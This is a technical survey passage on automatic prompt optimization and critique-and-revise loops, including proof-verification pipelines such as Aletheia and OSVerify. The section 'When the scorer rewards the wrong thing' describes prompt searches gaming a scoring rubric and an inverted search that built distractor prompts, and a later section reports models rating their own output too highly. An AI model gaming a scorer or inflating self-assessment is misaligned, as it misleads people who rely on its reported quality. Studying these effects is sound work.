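| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
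| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 64.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 65.2 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks and lost on AIME. It used most of its rollouts to score candidate prompts and needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to find the best ones.

The largest gains, on HotpotQA, are probably due in large part to the starting prompt, which contained so little information that it was easy to improve. The instance that writes the second search query began with "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query", which doesn't mention that a first search has already happened. GEPA's version adds that the first search has usually covered one part of the question and that the new query should look for whatever is missing. A person who knew the system could have written that in a minute or two.

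One way to judge how much of the rest comes from the written diagnosis is to compare GEPA with a search that has none, as *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) does. Like APE, the simpler search shows a model random examples, asks for a prompt, scores it and keeps the best so far. On GPT-4.1 mini, both methods averaged 61.14 across the same six tasks, up from 50.20. The simpler search used 55% fewer rollouts and cost $7.70 per task on average, against $11.34 for GEPA. GEPA did better on HotpotQA (65.0 to 59.0) and LiveBench-Math, while the simpler search did better on HoVer, PUPA and IFBench.

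The tie depends partly on Chen's decision to give the simple search far more rollouts on HoVer after a short run there scored only 45.67. With that score, the simple search would have averaged 59.64. Each result also comes from a single run. Still, most of GEPA's gain seems achievable without any criticism, and reading traces probably helps mainly when a failure could have occurred at any of several steps.

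### Whether current models still benefit

Early prompt searches used models that often misread instructions and didn't reason unless told to. Results from 2026 are much more mixed. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran six prompt-optimization methods on Claude Haiku 4.5, three times on each of four tasks. Of the 72 runs, 49% ended with a prompt that scored below the unoptimized one. The average change in score was slightly negative on three of the four tasks.

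On the fourth task, HelpSteer2, all six methods improved the score, the best from 68.0 to 74.8. This task rewards grading against a rubric in a structured data format, which Haiku could produce but didn't unless told to, writing ordinary prose instead. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a prompt search works when the model can do something useful that it doesn't do by default. They suggest first generating 10 to 20 candidate prompts, at a cost of about $5, and continuing only if the best beats the original by more than 2 points on 20 held-out questions. However, they derived that threshold from only four tasks, and 20 questions are too few to measure a 2-point difference reliably.

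Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tested six prompt optimization methods on eight models with 559 chess puzzles. The starting prompt was one sentence asking for the best move. Four models improved significantly with at least one method. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, from 26.3% to 33.9%, while Qwen3.8 27B, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Jev 1.13 (a model that picks from a list of legal moves) each gained about 2 points. GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 showed no significant gain, and no method raised Luna's average.

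Of the eight models, only Luna and Muse Spark wrote at length before choosing a move, using about 1,500 and 8,200 tokens per call. The others that write text used about 15 or fewer. This fits the idea that reasoning models already do much of what a better prompt would get them to do, although the evidence comes from only two models. Rewritten instructions were also not the main source of the largest gain, which was Flash Lite's. The prompts that helped it most were about 78% worked examples, and GEPA raised its score by only 0.7 points.

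Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, report similar results for qwen3.8-flash, a reasoning model. GEPA changed its score on a financial analysis task by 0.2 points, which is within the noise. On hard science questions, GEPA accepted no rewrites in 28 rounds. A prompt can't supply knowledge the model lacks, and no wording helped when they cut the output limit to 150 tokens. Their test sets were often very small, so a null result could hide a modest gain.

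*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) examines which edits help, using 2,095 successive prompt revisions across five models, including GPT-5.2. Of 60 associations between a type of edit and a change in accuracy, two survived correction for the number of tests, both on tasks that require following a sequence of steps. Edits that told the model to monitor its reasoning were associated with gains about 6 points higher, and edits that added redundant material with gains about 6 points lower. These are correlations, and cause and effect are hard to separate because a search may add certain text when the previous prompt was doing badly.

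### Prompts that fit the examples too well

The highest score among many candidate prompts exaggerates how good that prompt is. Suppose ten prompts are each right on 70% of questions, and a program tests each on a separate random set of 20. The highest of the ten scores will be about 85% on average, purely by luck. Using the same 20 questions for all ten prompts reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

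In Chen's experiments, GPT-4.1 mini solved 80% of the AIME validation problems and 48% of the test problems with the same prompt. On LiveBench-Math, a longer search raised validation accuracy but lowered test accuracy. Pryzant and colleagues had earlier found that test scores peaked after about three rounds.

Developers have tried to limit this through the prompt writer's instructions. In *CEPO* (2026), the role prompt tells the model to turn failures into general rules and to avoid fixes for individual cases. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an agent that keeps notes on what has helped and chooses the final prompt from that whole history. In one case its choice scored 52.0% on the test set, compared with 49.3% for the prompt with the best validation score, a difference of only four questions out of 150. Adding randomly drawn validation examples is a safer remedy if people have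 the resources to label them.

### Prompts that fit one model

A prompt can also fit one model too closely. Lesort and colleagues took the best chess prompt from each of seven models and gave it to the other models. Of 49 pairings, 31 scored above the recipient's baseline, 16 scored below it and two matched it. Flash Lite's prompt, which had produced the largest gain on its own model, made five of the seven others worse. Jev's prompt raised the average of all seven, and took DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, higher than it scored with any prompt the searches had found for it.

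In other studies, the effect of moving prompts between models ranges from good to slightly harmful. Agrawal and colleagues moved prompts from Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 mini and gained 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts that GEPA had developed on GPT-4.1 mini itself. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped system prompts among 11 models on a test of logical inference and found an average loss of 1.4%. In *APO-DD* (2026), some prompts that had helped Qwen3.5 9B left Gemma 4 12B below its starting score.

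A likely explanation is that optimized prompts mix facts about the task with corrections for one model's bad habits. The facts, such as what the second search is for, should help any model that lacks them, but the corrections are useless to a model without those habits and may distract it. A developer who switches models should test the old prompt against a plain one before keeping it.

### When the scorer rewards the wrong thing

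A prompt search optimizes for whatever its scorer measures. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by reversing GEPA's goal, so that it searched for instructions that made GPT-5 mini fail. The resulting prompt kept the task description and the required answer format but added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. It lowered the model's accuracy on AIME from 76% to 10%.

The same thing can happen by accident. On the financial analysis task where qwen3.8-flash had gained nothing, Yang and Li found that GEPA raised GPT-6's score from 0.70 to 0.84. The new prompt included style rules that closely matched the scoring rubric, which the prompt writer had reconstructed from feedback on failed answers. Without those rules, the score fell by 0.035, so about a quarter of the gain came from copying the rubric. The exact share is uncertain because the final test had only 20 examples and Yang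 and Li also report a score of 0.89 for the same search.

Copying the scorer's rubric into the prompt does no harm if the rubric describes what users want. If it doesn't, the answers get worse while the score rises. Held-out examples won't reveal the problem, because the same scorer marks them. Finding it requires a different scorer, or a person who reads the prompt and some of the answers.

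## The reviewer: critique and revision

A reviewer reads the finished answer, so it can object to something specific, whereas a prompt writer has to guess how an answer might go wrong. Critique-and-revise loops rely on the idea that a model can recognize a mistake more easily than it can avoid making it, which is true of some tasks but false of many others.

### The steps of the loop

Correcting the answerer's mistake in the tablet exchange took five steps:

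1. Detect: the reviewer notices that something is wrong.
2. Locate: it traces the problem to the figure of 80 hours.
3. Explain: it points out that ten tablets have only nine gaps between them.
4. Rewrite: the answerer changes 80 hours to 72, and with it the day and time.
5. Stop: the reviewer finds nothing more to object to, and the harness returns the answer.

If the reviewer misses an error, the answer stays wrong. If it objects to a correct answer, the answerer may spoil it. Suppose that a share a of first answers is right, and that one round of review fixes a share f of the wrong ones and breaks a share b of the right ones. The new accuracy is

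a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f,

which is higher than a only if f/b is greater than a/(1 − a). A model that is right half the time gains whenever f is larger than b. For a model that is right 95% of the time, f has to be more than 19 times as large as b. The same reviewer can therefore help on hard questions and do damage on easy ones.

### Self-Refine

*Self-Refine*, the best-known early loop, uses one model M for every step. With x for the request, y_t for the current version and f_t for the feedback on it, each round consists of

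f_t = M(p_feedback, x, y_t)
y_t₊₁ = M(p_refine, x, y₀, f₀, …, y_t, f_t)

The second line includes every earlier version and its feedback, so the model can avoid repeating mistakes. The loop ends after four rounds, or earlier if the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score. Worked examples in the feedback prompt show the model how to identify the exact phrase at fault and propose a change. In one case, a program added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The feedback was that this was slow and could be replaced with the formula N(N + 1)/2, which the next version used.

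The gains varied widely between tasks. With GPT-4, a judge preferred the refined dialogue reply 74.6% of the time and the original 25.4%. The share of programs that the model sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, and accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 92.9% to 93.1%.

The loop failed on math at the first step, feedback. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its math answers, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong, so it must have approved at least three quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

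Specific feedback mattered most when the model would not otherwise know what to change. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. The scores for speeding up programs were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. Later rounds of revision helped less than the first. The average score for writing a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after the first round, then to 46.7 and 49.7.

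### Correction without outside information

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could correct their reasoning without help from tools, people or an answer key. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in its context. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

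| Model and test | First answer | Correction guided by the answer key | One round without the key | Two rounds without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Some earlier studies had reported large gains because their programs used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. Such a program never revises a correct answer, so b is zero and accuracy cannot fall. On a multiple-choice test, even random guessing among the other options would then raise the score. Without the key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems, and when it changed one, it more often broke a correct answer than fixed a wrong one. Llama 2 70B's accuracy on GSM8K fell much further, from 62.0%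 to 36.5% after two rounds.

Huang and colleagues also found that some loops looked good because the first prompt was poor. *Self-Refine* included a task of writing a sentence with given words, and its feedback prompt spelled out the requirements more fully than its first prompt did. In a rerun with the original prompts, seven calls raised the share of words included from 53.0% to 61.1%. With better instructions in the first prompt, a single call reached 81.8%, and the loop then lowered this to 75.1%. If a reviewer keeps making the same complaint, it probably belongs in the answerer's instructions.

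In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed work up to May 2024 and reached a similar conclusion. They found no major study in which a model improved its best first answers on general tasks using only feedback it was prompted to write. Models could usually revise an answer well when they had reliable feedback, so the bottleneck was producing that feedback.

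Their survey identifies three situations where correction did work. In the first, checking is much easier than answering. If a user asks for politicians born in New York, for example, the reviewer can check each name separately. In the second, reliable feedback comes from outside the model, such as an error message from running a program. (Loops for proofs, software and diagnosis often depend on such feedback.) In the third, developers train the model to give feedback or revise, often with more than 100,000 examples.

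Kamoi and colleagues also set out what a fair test requires. If the reviewer has a search engine and the answerer doesn't, an improvement may show only that search helps, because the answerer could have searched before writing. A program, however, can't be run until it has been written, so running the first attempt produces information that wasn't available earlier. This gives the loop a real advantage over a better first prompt.

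### Why a separate reviewer can help

A reviewer with its own tools or different weights may notice mistakes that the answerer could not. Even a reviewer with the same weights may help, because a model may treat a mistake differently when it appears in someone else's message rather than its own.

To test this, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error in two places. In one version, the model's own message already contained the error ("The answer is 3" to the question of what 1 + 1 is), and the model could continue writing. In the other, the error was in the user's message, and the model wrote a reply. Tsui defines the blind spot as

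1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's message) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the mistake is in the user's message, but only 20% of the time when it is in the model's own message, the blind spot is 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open models that do not reason at length before replying was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

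Tsui attributes this mainly to training data. In several common training sets for such models, the typical example contains no words that mark a change of mind, such as "wait" or "hold on", while in sets generated by reasoning models it contains 30 to 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no training, reduced the blind spot of the tested models by 89.3% on average. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so current models probably gain less from a separate reviewer in this respect.

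The 64.5% figure also comes from errors that Tsui inserted. When Tsui showed models real mistakes that models had made, placed in a user message, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch some of the rest. Moving an answer into another message is therefore unlikely to help models catch most real mistakes. This fits the small, statistically insignificant advantage Claude Opus 4.6 had when it looked for planted errors in a fresh session.

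Tsui's two versions differ in more than the message role, because the model continues its own sentence in one and starts a reply in the other. Chen, Su and colleagues controlled for more of these differences in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (June 2026). They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept only the problems on which the model carried on without objecting. They then repeated the claim in a new message labeled as coming from the user, a tool or a memory stored in the system message. The claim was byte-for-byte identical in every version, as was the instruction that followed, which asked the model to audit its reasoning and name any mistake. In the baseline, the model received this instruction without the repeated claim.

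The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each. In ten of them, at least one of the new labels significantly increased how often the model explicitly named and rejected the claim. The largest increase in each ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points, and nine of the ten remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Llama 3.3 70B went from rejecting none of the 30 false claims in math problems to rejecting 26 when the claim appeared as a stored memory.

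Repetition explains little of this effect. For Qwen2.5 72B, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the correction rate by 6.7 points, compared with 53.3 for the memory label. Putting the claim in plain brackets in a separate message raised it by 16.7 points, so part of the effect comes from separating the claim from the rest of the text.

However, the new labels did not make the final answers more accurate. Without a new label, Qwen explicitly rejected the false claim in only 16.7% of cases but reached the right answer in 76.7%, because it often recalculated without mentioning the mistake. With the memory label, it rejected the claim in 70.0% of cases and reached the right answer in 80.0%. Llama's final accuracy fell from 70.0% to 56.7% under the same label, although it now rejected most of the false claims. Chen and colleagues tested eight changes in final accuracy and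 found none significant, though a moderate change would be hard to detect with 30 problems.

So the message role strongly affected whether a model reported an error, but had no clear effect on whether it recovered from one. Reporting errors is a reviewer's job, and it helps a person or program decide whether to trust the answer. But the harness in this experiment repeated only the claim already known to be false. A real harness has to pass on the whole answer and leave the reviewer to find the mistake.

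The wording around the claim also matters. In a related test, the models adopted a false claim from an outside message at most 3.3% of the time on problems they had solved correctly. When Chen and colleagues told Qwen to treat the memory as true and not to verify it, the rate rose to 70%. A harness that presents an answer to the reviewer as already checked could well have a similar effect.

### Models favor their own output

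A reviewer that shares the answerer's weights may also rate the answer too highly. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), early studies found that models systematically preferred their own outputs. Later work found that leading models could recognize those outputs, and that the preference was stronger when recognition was better. Further training increased both.

Some of this apparent bias may be good judgment. As *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out, a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's may be right every time. A fair test needs an independent measure of quality, such as human ratings, tasks with known answers, or verdicts from models that wrote neither text. The bias is harder to test on open-ended tasks, which have no answer key. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) focuses on these tasks and tries to reduce the bias by examining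 two possible causes, the style of the responses and the data used in the later stages of training.

In an interview for Communications of the ACM's *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liangming Pan of the University of Arizona described tests of six models on translation, text generation and math, in four languages. All six were biased toward their own output, and the bias grew with each round of self-refinement. The wording often became clearer while the quality of the answer stayed the same. Larger models were less biased and better at fixing their mistakes.

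A rising score is therefore poor evidence that the answer is improving when the same model writes and reviews it, and a loop that stops at a certain score may stop too early. The same bias could have inflated the dialogue result in *Self-Refine*, where GPT-4 wrote the replies, refined them and then judged which version was better. But the bias doesn't necessarily favor the refined version, since GPT-4 wrote both. Its choices also agreed with human ones 71% of the time on that task.

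### False alarms

Telling a lenient reviewer to be harsh can make it catch more errors, but it can also make it raise more false alarms. Suppose an answerer gets 90 of 100 questions right, and a moderate reviewer objects to six of the ten wrong answers and nine of the right ones. With a harsher role prompt, the reviewer objects to eight wrong answers and 27 right ones. Now 27 of its 35 objections are false alarms, each of which could lead the answerer to change a correct answer.

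The effect of a harsher review prompt is hard to predict. Huang and colleagues tried several prompts on samples of 200 questions. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round when they asked it to report any serious problems, and to 91.0% when they asked it to verify whether the answer was correct, a difference of only six questions. Asking Llama 2 to report problems lowered its accuracy much more than asking it to verify the answer on GSM8K (to 43.5%, against 58.0%), but less on CommonSenseQA (to 37.5%, against 24.0%).

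A general warning about errors may not even help a model find them. Chen and colleagues told Qwen that its intermediate arithmetic might be wrong, without repeating the false claim. Qwen then explicitly rejected the claim in none of the 30 problems, compared with 16.7% under the neutral instruction. It usually recalculated the answer without saying which figure had been wrong.

Training can make a reviewer much better at finding errors, but it doesn't eliminate false alarms. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used human judgments to train OpenAI models to write critiques of code. The models, called CriticGPT, caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. For naturally occurring mistakes in model-written code, human raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training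 data that people had rated as flawless, mostly in tasks that did not involve code.

But the critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. In an automatic loop, no person filters the objections, so the instance that revises the answer has to recognize the bad ones.

### Which instance needs the stronger model

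Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, measured how much each part of the loop depends on the size of its model. They used a separate instance, the reviser, for rewriting, and varied the size of one model at a time while keeping the other two at the largest size. The Qwen3 models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (weights), and each pipeline ran for one round.

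The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst scores as each model's size changed. In meeting planning, the model must fit appointments into a day, and in the logic puzzles it must fill in a grid from clues.

| Task | Answerer | Reviewer | Reviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting planning | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 |
| News summaries | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 |
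| Speeding up programs | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 |

The reviewer's size mattered least on every task, including a fifth in which the model wrote a missing sentence for a story. The same was true of Google's Gemma 3 models. Still, compared with giving the reviser no critique, using the smallest Qwen3 reviewer raised scores by an average of about 10 points on meeting planning, 8 on logic puzzles, 9 to 11 on speeding up programs and 5 on summaries.

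This is consistent with the earlier finding that feedback is the bottleneck, because a larger reviewer was not much more reliable in these tests. When Yang and colleagues graded samples of critiques by hand, 70% of the largest reviewer's critiques of logic puzzles were not misleading, compared with 64% of the smallest one's. The larger model's main advantage was that it noticed more errors. In one meeting plan, both reviewers saw that a meeting was too short, but only the larger one saw that another fell outside the person's available hours. A much more accurate reviewer could still help a great deal.

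A weak reviser could make answers much worse. With the other two models at the largest size, 12 of the 30 combinations of task and reviser size scored below the first answer. Yang and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the smallest reviser had made an answer worse. In 41 of them, the reviser changed correct parts of the answer even though the critique was not misleading. In the other nine, it followed bad advice that the largest reviser had ignored.

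A developer who can afford only one strong model should therefore probably use it to write and revise, and try a cheap model as the reviewer. This advice is less certain for reasoning models, since the experiments limited every output to 700 tokens. The comparison with uncritiqued revision also leaves out a simpler use of the extra calls, answering the question again from scratch.

### Refining or sampling again

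*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) combines review with voting. The method samples eight independent solutions to a math problem and puts each through four rounds. In every round, the model continues or rewrites the solution, criticizes it and then corrects it. A majority vote over the eight final answers decides the result. The model revises each solution separately, so a bad revision affects only one of them.

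This beat a plain vote over eight samples in 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math 7B went from 79.0% to 81.6% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 39.5% to 47.2% on a harder set of math olympiad problems. The much weaker Qwen2.5 1.5B went from 29.4% to 58.0% on MATH500.

But the refined method makes 104 model calls per problem (eight for the first solutions and 96 for the rounds), while the plain vote makes eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they held the number of samples constant rather than the amount of computation. Their results show that refinement can improve a set of samples, but not that it is better than a larger vote that uses the same amount of computation.

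They also ran the method without the critique, so the model corrected each solution without a list of errors. Qwen2.5 1.5B still reached 55.6% on MATH500, so about 26 of the 29 points it gained over plain voting did not require a critique. Repeated rewriting gave this small model more chances to finish or repair a solution, and the critique added only 2.4 points.

### Critics trained for one answerer

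Voting does not work for essays or research reports, and a reviewer cannot test whether they are correct. A critique may be more useful for these texts because it can show the answerer which quality to improve. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, argue that its value also depends on which model receives it. In their first experiments, larger reviewers wrote critiques that a judge model rated more highly, but these barely improved the revisions. Giving the same critique to a larger answerer improved the revision substantially.

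They therefore trained an 8-billion-parameter critic to help one particular answerer, Qwen3 8B. For each first draft, the critic writes four critiques, and the answerer produces a revision from each. A judge model then reads the request, the draft, the critique and the revision together. It considers whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the answerer followed it and whether that aspect of the text improved, and gives a score r from 1 to 10. Training makes critique i more or less likely according to

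A_i = (r_i − mean of the four scores) / (standard deviation of the four scores).

All four critiques concern the same draft and go to the same answerer, so the comparison is mainly between the critiques. A critique gets little credit if the answerer can't act on it or if the text improves for an unrelated reason.

The trained critic raised the score of the answerer's drafts on WritingBench, a test of many kinds of writing, from 72.33 to 75.11. An untrained critic with 120 billion parameters raised it to 73.82. Kim and colleagues also checked whether the content of the critique mattered. Drafts revised without a critique scored 73.30, and those revised with a generic critique scored almost the same, 73.34. Drafts revised with critiques the trained critic wrote for other drafts scored only 72.88. Most of the gain therefore came from advice about the particular draft.

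Four studies compared revision with and without a critique, and the gain varied widely:

| Study | Task | Gain from the critique |
|---|---|---|
| *Self-Refine* | Reversing sentiment | 43.2 |
| *Self-Refine* | Speeding up programs | 2.7 |
| Yang and colleagues | Speeding up programs | 9.0 to 11.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | Meeting planning | 9.7 to 10.3 |
| Bilal and colleagues | MATH500, two models | 1.2 and 2.4 |
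| Kim and colleagues | WritingBench, trained critic | 1.8 |

The scales differ, so the sizes are only roughly comparable. The first figure is so large because revision without feedback failed completely on that task.

Matching the critic to the answerer also helped. Kim and colleagues trained three critics from the same starting point, each for a different answerer, and used their critiques to produce training examples for Qwen3 8B. Training on these examples raised Qwen3 8B's score from 72.33 to 75.96 when the critic was made for it, 75.08 when the critic was made for Qwen3 4B, and 74.62 when the critic was made for Llama 3.2 3B. Even the worst match gave a clear improvement, which suggests that much of what a critic learns carries over to other answerers.

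*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) instead tailors the feedback to the answer. One model writes a list of criteria for the particular question and answer, and describes what each score means. A second model takes one criterion at a time, gives a score and a reason, proposes a concrete edit and rewrites the answer. Human raters found these lists more relevant than a fixed checklist (3.97 against 3.33 out of 5) and slightly more complete.

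When GPT-5 compared the answers before and after revision, it rated 73.17% as improved and 6.72% as worse. GPT-5 had written the training examples, so it may have favored revisions that resembled its own. It also scored each revision only on the criterion that had prompted it, so an edit that added a missing step could have counted as an improvement even if it introduced a mistake elsewhere.

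## Review loops in proofs, software and medicine

A proof, a large program or a diagnosis can take hours of work, and one early mistake can ruin everything that follows. Developers have built review loops for all three. Reviewers can check a program against test results and a diagnosis against results such as blood tests, but in most of the mathematical systems the reviewer has only the text of the proof and its own judgment.

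### Proofs that only a model has checked

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, requires full proofs, so a program can't grade the work by comparing final answers. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used one model as both solver and verifier on the six problems of 2025, with all tools turned off. Their procedure has five steps:

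1. The solver writes a proof. Its role prompt tells it to report partial results rather than guess.
2. The model reviews its own work and improves it.
3. The verifier goes through the proof line by line and writes a bug report, without fixing anything. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be true but the argument is incomplete.
4. In an optional step, the model rereads the report and deletes mistaken objections.
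5. The solver repairs the proof, or rewrites passages that it thinks the verifier misunderstood, and the verifier checks it again.

The program accepts a proof that passes the verifier five times, and gives up if serious faults persist. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the program solved five of the six problems. MathArena, an independent evaluation project, had let each model write 32 solutions and pick its best one, and the chosen solutions scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively. MathArena also ran the program on a university contest held after the code's release. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the program and 57.7% without it.

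The verifier may account for only part of the improvement, because Huang and Yang report no scores for a version without it. Gemini almost always used up its 32,768 thinking tokens on the first attempt, so the second step, which comes before the verifier, helped by giving it more tokens to think with. The pipeline can also use far more computation than 32 attempts. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which reran it on other problems, describes up to 30 rounds of checking and repair in each run and up to 100 runs per problem.

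Requiring five passes makes verification stricter. If the verifier misses a certain error 30% of the time, and the checks are independent, the error survives all five with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. But if the verifier wrongly objects to a sound proof 10% of the time, the proof has only a 59% chance of passing all five. The checks are also not fully independent, since the same model makes them all, and an error it can't recognize will survive any number of checks.

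DeepSeekMath-V2, a model trained both to grade proofs and to write them, relies even more heavily on repetition. While building it, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*) found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one reply tended to call it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. For the hardest problems, the program starts with 64 proofs and 64 reviews of each, or 4,096 reviews. In every round, it takes the 64 highest-scoring proofs, pairs each with eight of its reviews (preferably ones that found a fault), and has the model write a new proof from each pair. It stops when a proof passes all 64 reviews, or after 16 rounds.

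The model solved five of the six IMO problems of 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the proofs. These scores reflect the training, the search and the review together, so they don't isolate what the reviewer adds.

Google DeepMind's Aletheia allows a fairer comparison. It is built on Gemini Deep Think, which already explores several ideas in parallel before answering (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*). Aletheia's generator writes a solution and its verifier checks it. A solution with small faults goes to a reviser, and one with a critical flaw goes back to the generator for a fresh start (Google DeepMind, 2026). The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution, which becomes the final output, or when the program reaches a preset number of attempts.

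Without tools, Aletheia scored 93% on 30 IMO-style problems graded by human experts. Deep Think, which uses the same base model, scored lower at every amount of computation that Feng and colleagues tried. They could not control Aletheia's computation exactly, but this is much closer to comparing them at equal computation than the test of Huang and Yang's pipeline was. The gain is also much smaller, since Google DeepMind reports a score of up to 90% for Deep Think.

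Aletheia's verifier is useful partly because it lets the system return no solution. Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. Feng and colleagues found that this saved their mathematicians time, because they had fewer wrong proofs to read.

The Aletheia paper suggests that hiding the solver's reasoning from the verifier helps because a long chain of thought can make a wrong conclusion look well supported. It also acknowledges, as quoted by InfoQ (2026), that Aletheia makes more errors than human experts and tends to misread ambiguous questions.

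### Checking the objections

A strict reviewer is useful only if most of its objections are sound. Another instance of the model can check them, as in the optional fourth step of Huang and Yang's pipeline. Shao and colleagues found that a verifier trained only to predict a proof's score could get the score right while inventing faults, so they trained a second model to check whether the faults were real.

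OSVerify, an open-source system from 2026, splits proof review between a proposer and a validator. The proposer breaks a proof into parts and lists possible errors, and the validator judges whether each possible error is not real, minor or substantial (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). The table shows the percentage of wrong proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones. All the methods used gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model that the developers chose so that the problems would be hard for it.

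| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | Research lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| Vote over 16 reviews | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| Proposer and validator | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| Proposer and trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

The zeros mean that a single review could meet the 5% limit only by passing every proof. OSVerify beat voting at every token budget the developers tested, so dividing the labor seems to help beyond the effect of extra computation. In another test on Hard2Verify, the developers used multi-agent debate to find errors and then added the validator. With no false rejections allowed, adding the validator raised the share of wrong proofs rejected from 71.2% to 80.8%. This is unusually direct evidence that one particular role helps, although the validator also added computation.

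OSVerify has also found errors in real research. Liu, who works on these systems, co-wrote an AI-assisted proof in number theory. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft, but OSVerify, running the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one. It also found mistakes in each of eleven papers by an internal OpenAI model, which OpenAI's own review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions held after revision.

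### Longer research projects

For a research problem, a developer has to decide what context each instance should keep as well as what task it should do. In Rethlas, another system that Liu describes, the writer keeps its context from round to round so that it has a record of dead ends. The referee starts each round with a fresh context that contains only the proof and its references. The loop ends when the referee finds no critical errors and no gaps.

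On an open question about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof, while Rethlas with GPT-5.5 found a correct argument in 44 minutes. Its proof contained one bad citation, caused by a rule in the harness that Rethlas must quote every outside theorem in full. The theorem it needed was in a copyrighted book, so it instead cited a survey whose version was too weak.

A single document becomes unwieldy when several instances pursue different ideas. Danus, which extends Rethlas, therefore keeps a graph of small claims, each with a proof that a verifier has accepted. Workers propose claims, and a main agent assigns the work but has no tool for adding claims. This separates the roles more reliably than a role prompt, which an instance might ignore. If a claim turns out to be false, the program removes it and everything that depends on it.

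On one problem in combinatorics, GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress, and Rethlas's own verifier rejected all three of Rethlas's drafts. Danus solved the problem in about five days. It proved 3,157 claims, but the final proof needed only 499 of them, so much of its advantage probably came from searching more.

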